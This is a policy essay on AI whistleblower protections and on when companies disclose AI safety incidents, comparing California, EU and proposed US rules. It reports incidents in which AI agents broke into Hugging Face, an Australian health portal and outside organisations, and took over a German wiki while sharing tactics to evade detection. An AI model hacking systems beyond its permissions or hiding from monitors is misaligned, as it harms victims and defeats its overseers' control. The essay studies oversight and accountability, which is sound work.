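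The campaign to keep models' reasoning readable has had mixed results. Pachocki said at the start of September that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, and Koch points out that the company's own documentation describes it as harder to monitor. The capability limits Pachocki proposed in November would depend partly on progress in monitoring. Balesni had posted Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel that Pachocki could read, but Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 paper on the subject and may not have needed persuading.

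## Which disclosures whistleblower law protects

An employee whose managers refuse to fix a danger can take it to a regulator, but she will first want to know whether the company can fire her for it. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the whistleblower for making it.

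The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal think tank LawAI, Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. It has not passed one for AI, so employees of frontier developers depend mostly on the law of the state where they work, which for most of them is California.

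### Four questions about any whistleblower law

1. Who does it cover? Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors, former staff or job applicants.
2. What may they report? Most laws cover breaches of the law, and a few also cover dangers that are legal.
3. To whom may they report it? The choices include a manager, a government agency, a legislator and the public.
4. What happens if the employer retaliates? An employee may get her job back, lost pay or damages, but a lot depends on who has to prove why the company fired her.

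A whistleblower has to meet the conditions on all of the first three points, so a contractor with proof of a crime may have no protection if the law covers only employees.

| | California Labor Code 1102.5 | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, for all industries | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill; not law by early December 2026 |
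| Who | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What | A breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; weak security that could let outsiders steal AI technology |
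| To whom | A government agency; a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | The state attorney general; a federal authority; a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The company's internal channel; a public authority such as the EU AI Office; the public, under conditions | The US attorney general, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress; a manager or a colleague with power to investigate |
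| If the employer retaliates | Job back, lost pay, damages; a penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders against the company; legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Job back, double back pay with interest, damages |

All four require only a reasonable belief, so an employee who makes an honest and sensible mistake keeps her protection.

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

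Both California laws and the federal bill make such cases easier to bring. An employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway. Under Labor Code 1102.5, California also presumes retaliation if the company acts within 90 days of the report, though the company can rebut this. These rules apply only to reports the law covers.

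### The bill before Congress

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill then went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a statement by Grassley's office.

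In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley also tried to speed up the separate bill through unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unfinished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports to it. If neither bill passes with these protections before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

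The whistleblower bill protects reports about breaches of federal law but not state law, so it would not cover someone who reported only a breach of California's SB 53. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to a sponsor's office cited by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A breach of the same duties would then be a breach of federal law, so the whistleblower bill could cover reports of it.

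### An engineer who reports a legal danger

Suppose that Nadia, an engineer at a frontier developer in San Francisco, learns from an internal test that a few tricks can bypass a new model's safeguards, and that the model can then carry out cyberattacks that might do $40 million in damage. Her managers add filters that she thinks any competent hacker could defeat, and release the model. The company has followed its safety framework and has not lied about the risk. Nadia reports the test results to California's attorney general, and the company fires her.

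Labor Code 1102.5 doesn't protect Nadia, because she has no breach of the law to report. SB 53 doesn't either, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the attacks could do $2 billion in damage, SB 53 would protect her if she were responsible for managing such risks, but not if she had only built part of the product and seen the results.

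*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a similar company that also misrepresents its test results. If Nadia's employer had falsely claimed to have followed its safety framework, she could report that as a breach of SB 53, and Labor Code 1102.5 would protect her whatever her job.

European law might treat the release itself as a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Nadia could argue that weak filters don't meet this requirement. She can report to the EU AI Office from anywhere, but she would have to rely on a European country's courts for protection from retaliation. Those courts could probably do little for someone working in San Francisco, and a colleague in Dublin or Paris would be much better protected.

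The federal bill was designed for cases like Nadia's, but she would have to go to a federal official or Congress instead of the state attorney general. She would also have to show that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and the company would point to its filters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove this condition because it lets an employer defend itself with the response that the employee is criticising. They work for groups that support the bill, one of which helps whistleblowers, but their objection is sound. Federal employees can already report a substantial and specific danger without having to show that their agency responded badly.

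Nadia might have stronger protection in another state. Illinois protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law, and New York has a similar rule. She might also have a claim if her company is a federal contractor, because federal law protects contractors' employees who report such dangers. It is unclear how a court would apply that law to a model sold mainly to other customers. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would extend the federal protection to cases where a federal employee orders the retaliation, according to the U.S. Senate's *Record* (2026).

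Test results may also be trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore risk a lawsuit for sharing the documents, even where another law forbids the company to fire her.

### The same report from a contractor

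Omar does the same work as Nadia but is an independent contractor. Neither California law covers him, even if he finds a catastrophic risk or a clear breach of SB 53. The federal bill would cover him, and the EU rules already cover contractors.

If Omar is instead employed by an outside evaluator to which the developer has given access, Labor Code 1102.5 may give him some protection from his own employer if he reports a breach of the law. But the developer could end the evaluator's access or ask it to take him off the project. The federal bill probably wouldn't prevent this, because he is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor.

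This gap is serious because an evaluator may be the first outsider to learn that a company has published only its favourable results or designed a test to make a model look less capable. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also apply the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence that person's work through a contract.

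Congress has fixed a similar problem before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covered contractors' employees.

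### Journalists and outside evaluators as recipients

If Nadia gives the test results to a journalist, neither California law protects her. Bullock and Arnold think that the federal bill probably wouldn't either. The EU rules protect disclosure to the public in three situations:

- The whistleblower has already reported to an authority, which has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months.
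- She reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.
- She reasonably believes that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem, or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

Gitau and colleagues want similar rules in the United States, with an exception for classified information. Publishing can do harm, since a detailed account of how a model carries out an attack may help attackers. But if the law never protects publication, an employee has no safe option when officials ignore her. The European approach is a reasonable compromise because it usually gives an authority the chance to act first.

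Speaking privately to an outside evaluator such as METR is also risky. None of the four laws lists private evaluators as recipients of protected reports, so an employee depends on her company's permission. OpenAI and three researchers it fired in October 2026 still disagree about what staff were allowed to share with outsiders. A report to CAISI would probably be protected under SB 53, because CAISI is part of the federal government, but the same report to UK AISI would not. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients, at least for employees whose company has already invited those evaluators in.

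### Why SB 53 covers so few people

The draft of SB 53 that LawAI reviewed in 2025 covered employees and contractors of frontier developers. It set the threshold for a critical risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Before passing the bill that September, the legislature lowered the casualty threshold to 50 and added protection for reports about breaches of SB 53. It also removed contractors and limited the special protections to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

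These changes leave out many of the people likely to notice a problem, such as an engineer who reads server logs or a researcher who gets a strange result. They also leave some employees unsure whether the law covers them. An engineer who helped with one safety test might not know whether that made her responsible for risk until a court decided.

Employees have the least protection when the danger they report breaks no law, because Labor Code 1102.5 covers any employee who reports a legal violation. Even risk staff may lack protection in such cases, because the draft covered only certain kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides very effective help with making conventional explosives for terrorist attacks, which the draft's list left out. The final law has a similar list.

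LawAI thought the bill was "clearly drafted to minimize controversy", which is understandable given that the governor had vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of the new bill.

If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee and receive the rival's trade secrets under the pretence of whistleblowing. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it. These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but not who may make one, because an engineer outside the risk team gives nothing to a rival when she reports in confidence to the attorney general.

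Lawmakers may also fear receiving many vague warnings about the distant future. SB 53 already addresses this by requiring whistleblowers to have reasonable cause to believe that a danger is specific and substantial. It could apply the same test to all employees and contractors.

### Pay, visas and confidentiality agreements

Employees may stay silent even if the law covers them, because winning a case wouldn't restore everything they had lost. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57% of it in shares. The federal bill offers double back pay but doesn't mention shares, and courts have disagreed about how to treat them. An engineer who earned the median, half of it in shares, and was out of work for a year would get about $1.1 million in double back pay if the court counted the shares, and about $557,000 if it didn't.

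Neither sum would worry a large developer. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion one company might spend each year on paying staff in shares. The payout is 0.01% of that. They propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate. Fines alone would probably be enough to change a company's behaviour, while the threat of prison might make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern, even for misconduct.

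Many employees of AI companies are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. If the company fires them, they may have to leave the country long before a court hears their case. The bill doesn't address immigration status. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting such employees stay and work for a renewable period of up to two years while their complaint is pending. Officials would need to see credible evidence of retaliation, but the employee wouldn't have to win the case first.

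The bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. But an employee who doesn't know this may never make one. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC, even if an agreement hasn't stopped anyone from reporting. Gitau and colleagues would add a similar rule for AI, which would help staff before they decide whether to speak.

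### What makes people come forward

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for patterns in past whistleblowing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They recorded up to 58 facts about each case from interviews, news reports and academic work. They give some results as ranges because information was missing.

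| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | at least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Reported internally first | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

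Half the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, so a law that protected only reports to the government would protect many of them too late. A third or more had a grudge, but these were mostly cases of real wrongdoing. A regulator should therefore check an employee's claims even if she has a grudge.

At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The true figures may be about twice as high, because the sources often didn't cover these points. Other people probably stayed silent for the same reasons, but Beri and Baker had no sample of them to compare with the whistleblowers.

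The paper acknowledges other weaknesses in its sample. It includes only successful and well-known cases, and a case is more likely to become well known if the whistleblower is named publicly. The 13% figure for anonymity is therefore almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases had been chosen at random, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73% (arithmetic). All the cases date from 2020 or earlier, before the disputes at OpenAI over exit agreements and dismissals.

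The finding about moral motives has some independent support. An earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they could receive 15–25% of the money the government recovered. Half of them reported stress-related health problems.

### Paying for reports

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each, according to Bullock and Arnold. None of the four laws in the table offers a reward. Legal 500 notes that an employee of an AI company might receive one under the False Claims Act if the company defrauded the federal government.

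The best-known evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, so their staff can sue under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money recovered.

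This difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that rewards work. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, and employees may find false bills easier to recognise than other kinds of fraud. The study also covers only discovered frauds. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, which strengthens the case. They found less evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting, and the experimental results conflict.

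Rewards can also attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the harm depends on how often these reports fool the regulator, not on how many people send them. Suppose a regulator fines 60% of the companies that break a rule, and false reports lead it to fine 5% of those that obey. Breaking the rule then raises a company's risk of a fine by 55 percentage points. If false reports led it to fine 40% of the companies that obey, breaking the rule would add only 20 points, and companies would have much less reason to comply.

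That argument leaves out some of the burden of an investigation, which takes up engineers' time and may delay a release even if the company has done nothing wrong. In a close race, a rival would benefit from the delay and might encourage a weak complaint. A regulator can limit these risks by checking reports quietly before it opens a formal investigation, and by punishing people who knowingly lie.

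An opportunistic employee who will receive a percentage of a fine may also wait for the violation to grow before reporting it. This delay could do great harm if the violation involves a dangerous model, so an AI scheme should pay less to people who wait without a good reason, as the SEC's does.

A reward set as a percentage of the fine is also only large if the fine is large. SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a 10–30% reward would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million, and a 10–30% reward would be $15 million to $45 million.

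Nadia would receive nothing under either scheme, because nobody can fine a company for a danger that breaks no law. Paying whistleblowers makes most sense when they report breaches of laws that carry heavy fines. For other dangers, protecting their jobs and shares matters more.

### What a regulator needs to use a report

Employees are more likely to report if they believe somebody competent will read what they send. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite a count of 30 to 50 staff to sort them, which works out to about 500 to 830 each. The agency gave awards to 47 whistleblowers that year.

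An AI office would probably receive far fewer reports, since fewer people work in the industry, but each might take longer to assess. If an engineer writes that an agent reached the internet and the monitoring system missed it, the official assessing the report has to know which logs to ask for and how to read them. CAISI has relevant experts but a small budget. California's attorney general has lawyers and investigators but would probably need to hire or borrow engineers.

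The office also needs a secure way to ask questions, because a first report is seldom complete. The EU AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first in the world to specialise in AI. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can reply without learning who they are. People who used the channel to report a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection from retaliation until August 2026.

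Encryption does not protect a whistleblower if very few people knew about a test, because a regulator that asks the company for that exact result nearly identifies its source. The regulator could instead ask for all the safety tests from the same month. This takes longer and produces more to read, which is another reason for the regulator to have enough technical staff.

LawAI recommends a designated government office or hotline for reports about AI. Companies might worry less about their trade secrets if reports went to people trained to handle them. But if this were the only protected channel, an employee would have no protection for reporting elsewhere when the office failed to act, so the law should also protect reports to Congress or another authority.

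Some employees need advice before they report. Beri and Baker suggest that the government office could help them work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative already runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An employee may be more willing to consult a non-profit than an official, but the non-profit's advice does not give her legal protection.

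Finally, a regulator needs the power to check a report and act on it. The EU AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks SB 53. But SB 53 does not let him block the release of a model that complies with the law, even if a protected report shows that it poses a catastrophic risk. He could warn federal officials, but they may not have the power to block the release either.

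SB 53 also requires the attorney general to publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from covered employees, starting in 2027. These summaries could give the first official count of how many people use the law. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies fix problems themselves, that few employees qualify, or that those who do are still afraid to report.

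## When companies report incidents, and when they stay silent

When employees go to a regulator, it is often because their company has not reported the problem itself. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's limits. The company may be the only one that knows about the incident, and it can either report it or wait and hope that nobody finds out.

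### A model of the choice

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company R. This covers bad press, official questions and any advantage that rivals gain from the admission. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, it costs C, which is larger than R because the company then has to explain both the incident and the silence. Let q be the probability, in the company's judgement, that somebody will find out. The expected cost of silence is qC, so a company looking only to its own interest reports when

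qC > R, which is the same as q > R/C.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If R is 10 and C is 40, the company reports when q is above 25%. At 20%, the expected cost of silence is 8, which is less than R, so the company says nothing. At 30%, the expected cost rises to 12, so it reports.

Insiders, victims and outside evaluators all raise q, the chance that an incident comes out even if the company stays silent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an employee reveals the incident, a 10% chance that a victim traces the damage to the company and a 10% chance that an evaluator finds it in the logs, all independently. The chance that none of them exposes it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%, so q is 23% and the company stays silent. If better access doubles the evaluator's chance to 20%, q rises to 32% and the company reports, even though the evaluator would still miss the incident four times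 in five.

Changes to the two costs move the threshold.

| Change | R | C | The company reports if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| A regulator is lenient towards companies that report promptly | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| The regulator is just as lenient towards companies that hid the incident | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Rivals use an admission to win customers | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| Customers punish a cover-up twice as hard | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |

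Leniency encourages a company to report an incident only if the company loses that leniency by waiting. A regulator that forgives everyone reduces the penalty for reporting and the penalty for being caught after staying silent, so companies have no more reason to report than before.

The chance that an unreported incident will be discovered also grows with time. At 3% a week, it reaches 31% over twelve weeks. A manager who thinks only about next week's launch considers only the 3% risk and stays silent, although the company would do better to report.

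The company's calculation leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If a warning would save other companies and their users 30, it is worth the reporting cost of 10, even if nobody would otherwise find out about the incident. A self-interested company would still say nothing. The model ignores that some managers report because they think it is right, but a rule requiring reports is more dependable than relying on them to do so.

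### Why silence is not always bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked what a seller who knows the quality of a product will tell a buyer. They assumed that the seller can stay silent but can't lie. A sensible buyer then treats silence as bad news, so almost every seller ends up disclosing, in a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents in a year, and each can prove its number. If all stay silent, outsiders assume each had the average, 2. The developers with 0 and 1 look worse than they are, so they publish. Outsiders then assume an average of 3 for those still silent, so the developer with 2 publishes. The last two average 3.5, so the developer with 3 publishes. Only the developer with 4 is still silent, and outsiders can work out its number.

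The unravelling argument would make a reporting law unnecessary if it held for AI incidents, but it depends on outsiders knowing that each developer has something to disclose. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when outsiders can't tell whether a company has any information, because a company with bad news can then stay silent and look like one with no news.

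Suppose that 10% of developers have a serious incident in a given month and half of those report it. The chance that a silent developer had one is then about 5% (0.05/0.95), which would hardly worry a customer. If outsiders knew that 90% of developers had an incident and half of those reported it, that chance would be about 82%.

A developer can also avoid having anything to disclose by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found one of its 2026 incidents in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company that skipped such a review would look just as safe as one that had searched and found nothing. The company's lawyers might prefer to skip it. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* reports that four people told Reuters that attempts to widen OpenAI's investigations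 met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

One way to repair the argument is to require every developer to state each quarter how many incidents it found and how it searched for them. A developer that found none would have to say so, and an evaluator could check that claim. Failing to file a statement would itself be a breach.

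### Who spoke first in 2026

The dates of four disclosures give a rough test of the model. Those for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

| Incident | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who spoke first | From event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI), from 11 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July; of OpenAI's role, 21 July | Hugging Face | 5 days; OpenAI's role, 10 days |
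| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI), 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
| German wiki (OpenAI), from May | Some weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters | 96–126 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic), from April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days from the earliest tests |

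OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face but quick to disclose it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's own report. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It told the public on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the start of the attack, so its total includes nine days when OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible.

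Koch criticises OpenAI for disclosing the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. Hugging Face did announce it first, but according to the dates in OpenAI's own inquiry, OpenAI had nothing to disclose any earlier. OpenAI also concedes in the inquiry that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The case also gives little evidence about whether OpenAI would volunteer bad news, because q, the chance that others would discover its role anyway, was already high. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and investigators might well have traced the attack. OpenAI's first statement did not say what data its agents had reached or how long they had been inside. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack,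 and said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services.

In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the break-in and public disclosure. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that an agent had broken into a government website with statistics on health spending. It took at least 29 more days to tell the agency that runs the site, and the public found out 14 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days between the break-in and the email, rather than the 83 given here, because it uses the American date for the break-in. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the break-in on 18 July, but the timeline built from documents tabled in the Australian parliament is better evidence.

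OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI did need to check that the incident was real, but it could have sent a short warning while it did so, and the agency's staff would have known better than OpenAI which files mattered. OpenAI also sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public. Altman acknowledged the company's procedures had not been good enough.

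Australian officials caused part of the remaining delay. Staff at the agency, Services Australia, first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. One official wanted the institute told because "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A hacked agency has its own reasons to control the news, so the public may not hear about an incident even when a company privately notifies its victim.

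The model does not easily explain why OpenAI sent the email. Australian security agencies had not detected the break-in, so the chance of discovery, q, may have looked low. But the email came less than a week after journalists exposed another undisclosed incident, which probably made discovery seem more likely. OpenAI may also have just finished its checks, or thought it owed Australia a warning. The dates fit all three explanations.

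The other incident took place on the German wiki, a website that any visitor can edit. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) first reported it on 4 September. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The company replied that the wiki activity was unrelated to that attack and so did not belong in its report on the attack. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

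This is the clearest of the four cases of a company staying silent about something it knew, although the evidence for how long it knew comes from unnamed people. Executives could have thought nobody would notice, because the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and so had few users to complain. Its moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, but this did not bring the incident to public attention. q was higher because the pages were on the open internet, where two researchers looking for signs of runaway agents found them in late August.

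Of the two companies, only Anthropic was the first to report its own incident. It disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. It is unclear when Anthropic found the break-ins, so the delay could be due to slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

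Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. That admission probably lowered R, because a company that discloses second attracts less attention, and raised q, because journalists and researchers had begun to look for similar cases. Anthropic may have been more willing than OpenAI to disclose, but one disclosure at a favourable moment can't establish that. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

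The table includes only incidents that eventually became public, so readers can't tell from it how often companies succeed in hiding incidents.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require frontier developers to report some incidents to a government. Kodama and Chen describe most of the California and EU duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
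|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Code since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Which developers | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations | Similar to SB 53 | Those with a model trained on at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office exempts them |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
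| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue |

A fine for failing to report adds to C. Suppose each unit in the model is $1 million and the company has $5 billion in revenue. The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million, raises C from 40 to 41 and lowers the reporting threshold from 25% to 24%. The European maximum, $150 million at that revenue, raises C to 190 and lowers the threshold to 5%. California's fine therefore makes almost no difference to a company that considers only money, though SB 53 may still influence one that wants to obey the law or fears the publicity of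 a court case.

The EU's Code also doesn't let companies that sign it wait until they finish investigating to report an incident. They have to send a first report within the deadline, update it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports have to explain the chain of events and its root cause. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

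Most of the 2026 incidents fall outside SB 53's categories, because none is known to have hurt anyone. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a law too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack. The table gives one possible reading of how the rules might apply to each case, though a regulator or court could disagree.

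| Incident | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not, though the clause on deception is arguable | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Medicare portal | No | Doubtful: outside Europe, and officials rated the impact as low |
| German wiki | Arguable under the clause on deception | Doubtful: little damage |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Probably not | Probably, if the break-ins were serious enough |

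The clause on deception, which might also have applied to Ines's escaped agent, excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The statute also requires the behaviour to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The wiki case may come closest to qualifying, because the agents exchanged advice on avoiding detection when nobody was testing whether they would. A company lawyer could still argue that cheating on research tasks has little to do with catastrophe.

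New York's law would probably cover the same incidents as California's, because Kodama and Chen describe the two as very similar except for the reporting deadline and how detailed a safety framework must be. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't affect incidents that the law doesn't cover.

Where a reporting rule does apply, its effect depends on when the company discovers the incident, because the deadline is counted from that day. Five days from 20 July would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, and it had disclosed the attack publicly by 21 July. If the five-day rule had covered the Medicare break-in, the deadline would have been 17 August at the latest, 24 days before OpenAI's email. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI noticed the break-in, and a company that does not monitor its agents may never discover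 the incidents it is required to report.

OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI has an interest in such a rule because it already has to rebuild its own monitoring, and the law would make its rivals pay for theirs. The rule would also make admitting an incident less of a competitive disadvantage, because every developer would have to look for the same kind of incident.

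The proposal would correct an assumption, common when California wrote its law, that harm would appear as people adopted the models. Bommasani and colleagues made this assumption in their 2025 report to the governor, which recommended a system for reporting adverse events to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. The incidents of 2026 happened inside companies, during tests and research, where no customer could have reported them.

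Nobody outside government yet knows how many reports companies have filed under SB 53. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. EU law also requires the AI Office to keep companies' information confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy elsewhere, and the first summary will be an early example of how it does so. If the summary lists no reports, incidents may still have happened, since companies might have read the definitions narrowly or broken the law by not reporting.

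### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach to Washington. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

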